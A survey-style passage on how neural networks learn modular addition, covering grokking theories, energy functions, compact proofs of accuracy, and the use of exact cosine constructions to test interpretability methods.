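The loss of a quadratic network depends on its neurons only through sums of triple products, and at a random start in an infinitely wide network these sums change independently. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* tries to extend this independence to the whole of training. It replaces the list of neurons with a distribution μ over possible weights z, which moves according to

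∂μ/∂t = ∇ · (μ ∇Φ), with Φ(z) = Σ_i (∂L/∂ρ_i) m_i(z).

Here m_i is one of the triple products, ρ_i is its average over the neurons, and L is the loss as a function of these averages. The main theorem states that

dρ_i/dt = −C_i(t) ∂L/∂ρ_i, with C_i(t) > 0.

Each average would then approach its own target value. For example, the useful average for frequency k would approach 1 roughly as 1 − e^(−Ct).

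The theorem assumes real weights with a Gaussian start, products with an odd number of factors, and a field ∇Φ that respects every rotation and reflection of the weight space. The paper acknowledges that networks do not satisfy this symmetry condition by default and suggests enforcing it through the architecture. For modular addition, though, the condition cannot hold while the network is learning. Each m_i is a product of three weights, so its gradient contains products of two weights, which stay the same when all weights change sign. But the symmetry condition requires the gradient to change sign. Only a field that is zero everywhere meets both requirements, and a zero field does not move the weights. The theorem therefore does not explain how a network learns this task, and the paper's main text reports no experiments that could otherwise support it.

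Yarotsky and colleagues analyze large networks differently. For their simplified real-valued version of the problem, they expand the expected loss as a power series in training time. Each coefficient is a polynomial in p, the width N and the variance of the starting weights, and its largest terms show which kind of training occurs. For a three-way table, the different kinds of training meet when N grows like p² and the standard deviation of the starting weights shrinks like p^(−2/3). If the weights start much larger than that, the target is negligible at first and training mostly reduces the random initial output.

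They sum the series explicitly in four cases, and the formulas agree very well with their experiments. The first case is the early phase, when the target is negligible, and the second is the kernel regime. The third is a two-way table with symmetric weights, which they solve completely. The fourth is a four-way table, but that solution is valid only for gradient ascent, which raises the loss. None of the four describes feature learning on a three-way table, the case closest to modular addition.

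### Output weights first, hidden weights later

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides training into a lazy, an independent and an interactive stage. In the lazy stage the hidden weights barely change, and the output weights memorize the training answers using random hidden features. The hidden layer learns later, from the error signal passed back through the output layer.

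For each neuron, let S_c be the sum of its activations over all training pairs with answer c, minus the average of these sums. Once the output weights have settled, training pushes the neuron's activation on a pair with answer c by approximately

λS_c / ((AN + λ)(Bn + λ)),

where λ is the strength of weight decay, n is the number of training pairs, and A and B are constants that depend on the activation function. Without weight decay, the output layer can fit the training data exactly, and the push vanishes. Weight decay preserves a small error and so acts as the hidden layer's learning rate. Extra width weakens the push.

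The derivation assumes that any two training inputs overlap by nearly the same amount, but two inputs in modular addition share either one entry or none. Tian therefore directly checked the consequence that the theory needs, which is that different neurons have nearly uncorrelated activations. This held to within 8% throughout training.

The push on a neuron depends only on that neuron's own sums. In the independent stage, each neuron therefore climbs its own energy function,

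E = ½ Σ_c S_c².

The energy E is high when the neuron's activation varies strongly with the right answer. For a quadratic neuron and the complete table, the parts from u² and v² cancel, and E is proportional to Σ_k U_k² V_k², where U_k and V_k are the heights of the neuron's input waves at frequency k. A frequency with share s of the squared length contributes in proportion to s², so splitting the length equally between two frequencies halves the energy. Tian proves that for odd p every local maximum has a single frequency. The phase condition also follows, because the fitted output weight for candidate c is proportional to S_c, which is a wave with phase φ_u + φ_v.

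The theorem lists only maxima with φ_v equal to −φ_u or −φ_u + π. Neurons limited to those phases could not produce a sine of a + b, and Tian concludes that exact answers at this stage require complex weights. But the formula for E does not depend on the phases, so every combination of φ_u and φ_v gives the same E. The constructed networks show that real weights are enough when all these combinations are available.

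Neurons that learn independently can learn the same frequency. If all 48 frequencies for p = 97 were equally likely, covering them all would take about 214 neurons on average. The interactive stage reduces this duplication. Two further theorems show that training pushes neurons with similar activations apart, and that after the network has learned some frequencies, the energy keeps local maxima only at the missing frequencies. The residual in *Alternating Gradient Flows* has the same effect.

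In experiments with p = 71, networks with 2,048 neurons trained on 40% of the table grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. The output weights changed first and the hidden weights later. To test the role of the error signal, Tian also set the output weights to zero at the start, which removes its initial noise. Feature learning then sped up for p = 41, 89 and 127.

### How many pairs preserve the maxima

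When part of the table is missing, the energy function changes shape. Tian proves that its single-frequency maxima remain with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of random training pairs is at least a constant times p log(p/δ). For p = 97, p log p is about 444 pairs, or 4.7% of the table, but the constant is unspecified. Mohamadi and colleagues' classification bound grows faster, like p^(5/3), because it guarantees low error for every network with a large enough margin. In Tian's experiments, the share of the table needed for generalization fell as p increased, closely matching (log p)/p.

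The theorem guarantees that good maxima exist, but training can still end at a bad one. For p = 127 and 3,225 training pairs, more than five times p log p, training with the Adam optimizer produced cosine waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 it produced weights that memorized the training pairs and had a much higher energy. Tian warns that very long training could undo generalization, because memorizing solutions can have more energy when data are scarce.

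### Three stages with three quarters of the table

He and colleagues describe grokking from measurements instead of an energy function. They trained their ReLU network for p = 23 on 75% of the table, with a weight decay of 2.0, and tracked the phase error, the sparsity of the frequencies and the size of the weights:

| Stage | Training steps | Size of weights | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Up to about 2,200 | Rises quickly | Each neuron favors one frequency but still contains many others |
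| Pruning | About 2,200 to 10,000 | Still rises | Weight decay removes the other frequencies; test loss falls sharply |
| Slow clean-up | After about 10,000 | Falls | Test accuracy creeps up to 100% |

In the pruning stage, the loss gradient still enlarges the dominant waves while weight decay removes the rest. By the final stage the training loss is almost zero, so weight decay acts nearly alone and progress is very slow.

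Test accuracy started at about 5%, fell to 0%, and then climbed to about 70% during memorization. The network uses a shared input table, so it gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. About 72% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set, which accounts for the whole rise. At that point the network was still wrong on all of the remaining 37 or so test pairs, so the delayed generalization concerns only those pairs.

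The fall to 0% has a related cause. A pair that occurs in the training set in both orders counts twice in the loss, and the network learned such pairs first. By step 1,000 it got them all right but was wrong on every training pair that occurred in only one order, and therefore also on the mirror images of those pairs in the test set. This is probably because, early in training, the network responds mainly to how often each answer occurs with a and with b separately. Each answer occurs only once per row and column of the table, so the right answer for a pair included in only one order rarely occurs with either number in the training set.

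### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts disagree about how much the hidden layer learns during memorization. In Tian's lazy stage it remains almost random, whereas He and colleagues find that single frequencies already stand out when memorization ends. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* supports the second view. Its experiment used networks saved when they first reached 99% training accuracy, while their accuracy on held-out pairs was near zero. Replacing the weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases gave substantial accuracy on those pairs. As a control, the same procedure was applied to random weights to rule out that the replacement itself supplied the answer.

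This shows that many frequencies and phases were already roughly right. But the replacement also removes the memorized part of the weights and gives all the waves the same amplitude, which training had not yet done.

Tian's equations allow such early structure. If the output weights start small, the gradient on the hidden layer initially grows in proportion to S_c and to the training time, before the network has fitted its data. Some feature learning can therefore happen during memorization. The amount may depend on the set-up, since Tian used squared error and very weak weight decay, while the other two studies used cross-entropy and much stronger decay.

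The early push also bears on Gromov's report of grokking without regularization. Tian confirmed the result. He notes that it occurred with a large initial learning rate, and argues that the hidden layer then receives enough of the right signal before the output layer has fitted the data. On this view, weight decay is sufficient but not necessary for grokking. This conflicts with the three-stage account if read as a general explanation, because both of that account's generalization stages rely on weight decay to remove unwanted frequencies. He et al. infer this role for weight decay from the timing of their curves in one set-up, and something else must remove the unwanted frequencies in Gromov's networks.

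Features can form while the loss is flat, so the loss curve alone does not show when they form. A network with tiny logits can rank every right answer first while its cross-entropy is still close to log p. Similarly, during the plateaus in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, dormant neurons turn toward useful directions before they can lower the loss. In grokking, the hidden weights also continue to change while the training loss is flat, but that loss is near zero.

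### What the theorems leave out

| Theory | Loss | Training pairs | Starting weights | Part of training covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Cross-entropy | All | Very small | The beginning |
| *Alternating Gradient Flows* | Squared error | All | Vanishingly small | All, by an approximation |
| *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* | Squared error | All | Gaussian, infinite width | All, under a symmetry that fails for this task |
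| Tian | Squared error | All, or a random part in one theorem | Gaussian hidden weights, small output weights | Each stage separately |
| Yarotsky and colleagues | Squared error | All | Gaussian, in the limit of large networks | The loss curve in four special cases |

None of these theorems describes the whole process by which a network starts from ordinary random weights, trains on part of the table and eventually generalizes. Tian's paper covers more of this process than the others, but its theorem on partial data describes the energy function in the independent stage, not how the weights change. The paper also does not establish how long the network takes to move from one stage to the next, so its results cannot be used to predict the length of the delay in grokking.

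## What an exact solution adds to interpretability

Researchers have two ways to explain how a network does modular addition. One is to train the network, fit a description to its weights or activations, and test the description by removing or replacing parts of the network. Nanda and colleagues found the cosine algorithm this way. The other is to derive weights that solve the task and then check whether training finds them, as Gromov did.

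A description fitted to a network can match its outputs and still be wrong about how the network computes them. A derived formula for the weights is provably correct, but training may never produce those weights.

### Proof that a mechanism is sufficient

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) fits waves in a + b to the final layer of a recurrent network, with relative errors of 0.7% at frequency 47 and 0.5% at frequency 29, and treats this fit as establishing the network's algorithm. The fit is good evidence that the waves are present, but it does not prove that a network with only these waves would give the right answers. The hand-derived networks come with such a proof, which holds for every odd p.

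A description in words passes a similar test if someone can rebuild a working network from it. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) tries this with transformers whose weights come from written code instead of training. All 13 models rebuilt from 200-word descriptions of algorithmic solutions reached 100% accuracy on hidden test data. On average they had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for models rebuilt without a description. On language tasks, the rebuilt models lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

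### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

A description can also leave the main computation unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier studies of transformers did not explain how the hidden layer works. Nanda and colleagues described its inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues ran every input to check that it doubles the angle.

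Yip and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers with constant attention for p = 59. In most neurons, one frequency dominated and the output phase was twice the input phase. Write s for πk(a + b)/p and z for 2πkc/p. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ then adds

ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(z + 2φ)

to the logit of candidate c. Integrated over all phases from −π to π, this gives

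(2/3) cos(2s − z) = (2/3) cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is the useful wave. To derive it, let u = s + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2u − (2s − z)), and its sine part cancels by symmetry. What remains is cos(2s − z) times the integral of cos u cos 2u from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3.

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by a sum of rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines where on the curve the height is measured, and the size of its weights determines the width.

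This picture leads to an error bound that can be computed without running the network on any inputs. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2 and bound the error of the second part, which performs the multiplication. The curve for that part never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase it differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum differences gives a bound that depends only on the phases and widths, so one pass over the neurons covers every a, b and c. A further term allows for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

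| Frequency | Bound on relative error | Actual relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 22 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

Any bound below 1 is better than assuming that the layer outputs nothing. These bounds are still more than ten times the actual errors, because they are calculated as if all the rectangles' errors were in the same direction, while the errors mostly cancel. Even for 128 evenly spaced neurons, whose largest unwanted wave is 0.02% as high as the useful one, the method would give a bound between about 0.1 and 0.2.

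The interpretation did not fit every network. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. The actual errors were below 0.1 at 82% of the 358 main frequencies in those networks, with a median bound of 0.47.

The bound covers only the main frequency and the |x|/2 part, so it does not prove that the network gives a single right answer. Yip and colleagues leave a bound on the complete logits to future work. Comparing two fitted formulas shows that the omitted parts matter. The Clock formula, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), explained 98% of the variance in the logits, while the Pizza formula, which has the extra factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, explained only 86%. Attention in these networks was constant and could not multiply anything, but a researcher going by the fit alone would choose the Clock and might then conclude that attention did the multiplying.

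The |x|/2 part alone gave the reverse result, with 99% for the Pizza and 85% for the Clock. The x/2 part supplies the correction at frequency 2k that Zhong and colleagues also found. About 84% of neurons had their second-largest wave at twice their main frequency, so this correction is common in such networks. Separating the two mechanisms requires deriving what each part contributes.

### Guaranteed accuracy from compact proofs

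Yip and colleagues took their standard of evidence from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, who judge an explanation by the proof it makes possible. The proof is a computation on the weights that returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation lets the computation skip most inputs and still return a guarantee close to the true accuracy. The computation must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

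Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to a relative of modular addition. Their two-layer ReLU networks combine two permutations of five objects, which gives 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. The proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to write down an idealized version of the trained network.
2. Find the smallest lead of the right answer in the idealized network. Symmetry makes the lead the same on every input, so one input is enough.
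3. Bound how far the trained network's logits can be from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than that distance.

For example, the exact quadratic network for p = 97 has 384 neurons, and the right answer's logit leads by 194 on every input. If every weight of another network is within ε of the formula, each neuron's output differs by at most 4((1 + ε)³ − 1), and each logit by at most 384 times as much. If ε is at most 0.02, the right answer is therefore certain to have the highest logit on every input. Checking this takes one comparison for each of the 111,744 weights, whereas running all 9,409 inputs takes about 350 million multiplications in the output layer alone. The tolerance is strict because the argument again assumes that all errors act in the same direction.

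Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their proof took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. They found that many of the networks in that half did not follow the explanation. Some lacked neurons that the idealized network needs, and in others a vector that should be the same in all neurons varied. Among the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

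Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation, in which each neuron's weights are constant on certain subsets of the permutations called cosets. Proofs based on it could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Interventions on trained networks had not exposed this weakness. When the researchers repeated those interventions on a network where the explanation cannot hold, the results still supported it. They caution that a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, since a better proof might use it more efficiently.

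| Task | Cost of running every input | Cost of the proof | Guarantee | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | 2⁴⁷ operations | 2²⁵ operations | Accuracy of at least 95.3% | 99.9% |
| Largest of four numbers, shorter proof | 2⁴⁷ operations | 2²¹ operations | Accuracy of at least 70.2% | 99.9% |
| Combining two permutations | 2.20 seconds | 0.75 seconds | Accuracy of at least 50.4% on average | 100% |
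| ReLU layer for modular addition | All p² inputs | One pass over the neurons | Relative error of at most 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The first two rows come from Gross and colleagues, who trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their guarantees depended heavily on how the proof handled leftover noise in the weights. With a cruder treatment of that noise, one guarantee fell from 61% to less than 0.001%.

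### Numbers fixed before training

With a derivation, researchers can predict a number for networks that nobody has trained yet, while a fitted description applies to a network that already exists. For example, Morwani and colleagues calculated the largest possible margin and then trained a network that reached it. Marchetti and colleagues predicted how the width needed for many operands would grow, and Kam and colleagues predicted from algebra which tasks their complex-valued networks could learn.

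Other predictions fail because the derivation concerns a different kind of network. The formulas for two-layer networks use every frequency, but most of the 151 transformers Yip and colleagues trained used only three to five of the 29 available, a number the formulas don't predict. Accuracies calculated for random phases are also lower than those of trained networks of the same width.

### Known answers for testing methods

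Interpretability methods are hard to check on ordinary networks because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. *Tracr* (2023) avoids this problem by compiling readable programs into transformer weights. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that such weights are unrealistic because most are zero, and that a method tuned on them might not work elsewhere. It instead trains transformers to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights similar to those of ordinary networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists both approaches as ways to build benchmarks. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares methods for finding circuits, using the *InterpBench* models and published circuits from language models.

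Cosine weights avoid part of this objection, because they are dense and trained networks come close to them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a modular addition transformer as a test case. A crosscoder describes the activations in several layers as a sum of features from one learned list. The paper adds a penalty that pushes each neuron to depend on one dominant feature at a time. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the dominant feature's share could rise to 92% while the reconstruction error grew by only 25%.

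In the modular addition network, each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine of its frequency, so forcing it to rely on one feature should increase the error. The error did rise steeply once the share passed 60%, so the method failed where the known mechanism implies it should. However, the test used a trained network, so the account of its mechanism is only as reliable as earlier analyses of such networks.

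Hand-written weights have no such uncertainty, so they can be used to test the analysis methods themselves. For example, Fourier analysis misses the waves in the multiplication formula unless the residues are sorted by logarithm.

The addition identities can also guide the search for a mechanism in an unfamiliar architecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a network that receives images of a and b and generates an image of their sum. The identities require products such as cos x cos y, and the study finds the separate sines and cosines in the attention layer's output and the products inside the next layer.

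### Which details could have been different

Studying a single trained network is not enough to determine which of its features the task requires. Sager and colleagues showed that the number of neurons in use depends on the learning rule, and that the difference between rules grows with the layer's width. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, ordinary training effectively used 332, while training with equalized gradients used 2,046. Under ordinary training, the network used nearly all its neurons equally when it first fitted its training data. The effective share fell later, to about 60% to 67% by the time test accuracy reached 95%.

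A construction lets a researcher test a requirement more directly, by changing one property and keeping the rest fixed. He and colleagues varied only the spread of the phases and showed that the network also needs balanced phases.

Any claim that a detail is necessary must specify the kind of network. A ReLU network can do modular addition without waves, but a minimal-width network that multiplies its inputs cannot. We could not learn either fact from a fit to trained networks.

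Accuracy cannot settle such questions either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, which is addition mod 2. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running answer, by replacing those units' activations with activations from another sequence. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

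### Brute force, noise and symmetry

An exact solution can guarantee correct outputs even when there are too many inputs to run. Ten operands mod 97 have about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and the formula for ten operands covers them all. A derivation also holds for infinitely many values of p, while brute force has to check each p separately. The guarantee adds less when modular addition has few enough inputs to run them all. Even for permutations, the proof by Wu and colleagues saved less than two seconds.

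A more serious objection is that trained weights match the formulas only approximately. Yip and colleagues argue that finding roughly single-frequency weights in a network does not establish that it uses Gromov's formula. Gromov also measured the phases, but even if a network contains the cosine mechanism, other weights can still determine its answers. Compact proofs address this by bounding the mismatch, but the bounds are often too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues identify noise that builds up across a network's components as a central obstacle.

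A network can also match the formula on every residue but differ from it between residues. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) tests a transformer with the same five frequencies as the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed. It places the inputs on a circle and tracks the effect of small movements. Multiplying complex numbers would preserve the angles between these movements and their orientation, but the trained network distorts the angles and in places reverses the orientation. The network can still answer correctly because it receives only whole residues, and the task does not constrain its behavior between them. However, the result limits the claim that the network multiplies complex numbers.

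The hardest objection to answer is that language has no symmetry comparable to that of modular addition. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the sum unchanged, which makes Fourier waves the natural coordinates and lets a single input stand for all the others in a proof. Gross and colleagues proved guarantees for a task without a group operation, finding the largest of four numbers. But that task still has a short, exact definition, which most uses of language lack.

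### From formulas to larger models

Attempts to apply the cosine formulas to larger models have had mixed results. The formulas transfer well when modular addition is one part of a larger task. In *Assign and Add*, a two-layer transformer reads assignments such as b = 17 and then adds the values mod 59. The inputs to its hidden neurons have the form that Gromov's formula predicts, although the paper plots only one neuron as an example. The addition circuit, run in isolation on all pairs of numbers, was right on 99.94% of them.

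Language models also use waves to represent numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including evidence that hidden layers use low frequencies to estimate the size of an answer, while attention layers use high frequencies for modular arithmetic. The formula suggests what to look for in these models, but their complete procedure can differ from it even on tasks that look like modular addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds hours, days and months. The model first computes an ordinary base-10 sum using Fourier features, then converts the result to the right cycle, rather than adding mod 24, 7 or 12 in one step. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to the Fourier features.

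Guarantees have been harder to extend. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how a crosscoder could automatically supply the explanation for a compact proof, so that people would not have to write each proof by hand. The resulting bounds are informative for individual layers, but the bound for a whole language model is still too loose to guarantee anything.

He, Wu and colleagues accept a small probability of error instead of requiring a proof. They test claims such as "at most three attention heads carry the answer" by intervening on a running model until the evidence reaches a preset level. Across seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims. They had predicted how many interventions each claim would need, and 89% of the actual counts fell within the predicted range. The certificates identify which components carry an answer but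 do not give a formula for what those components compute.
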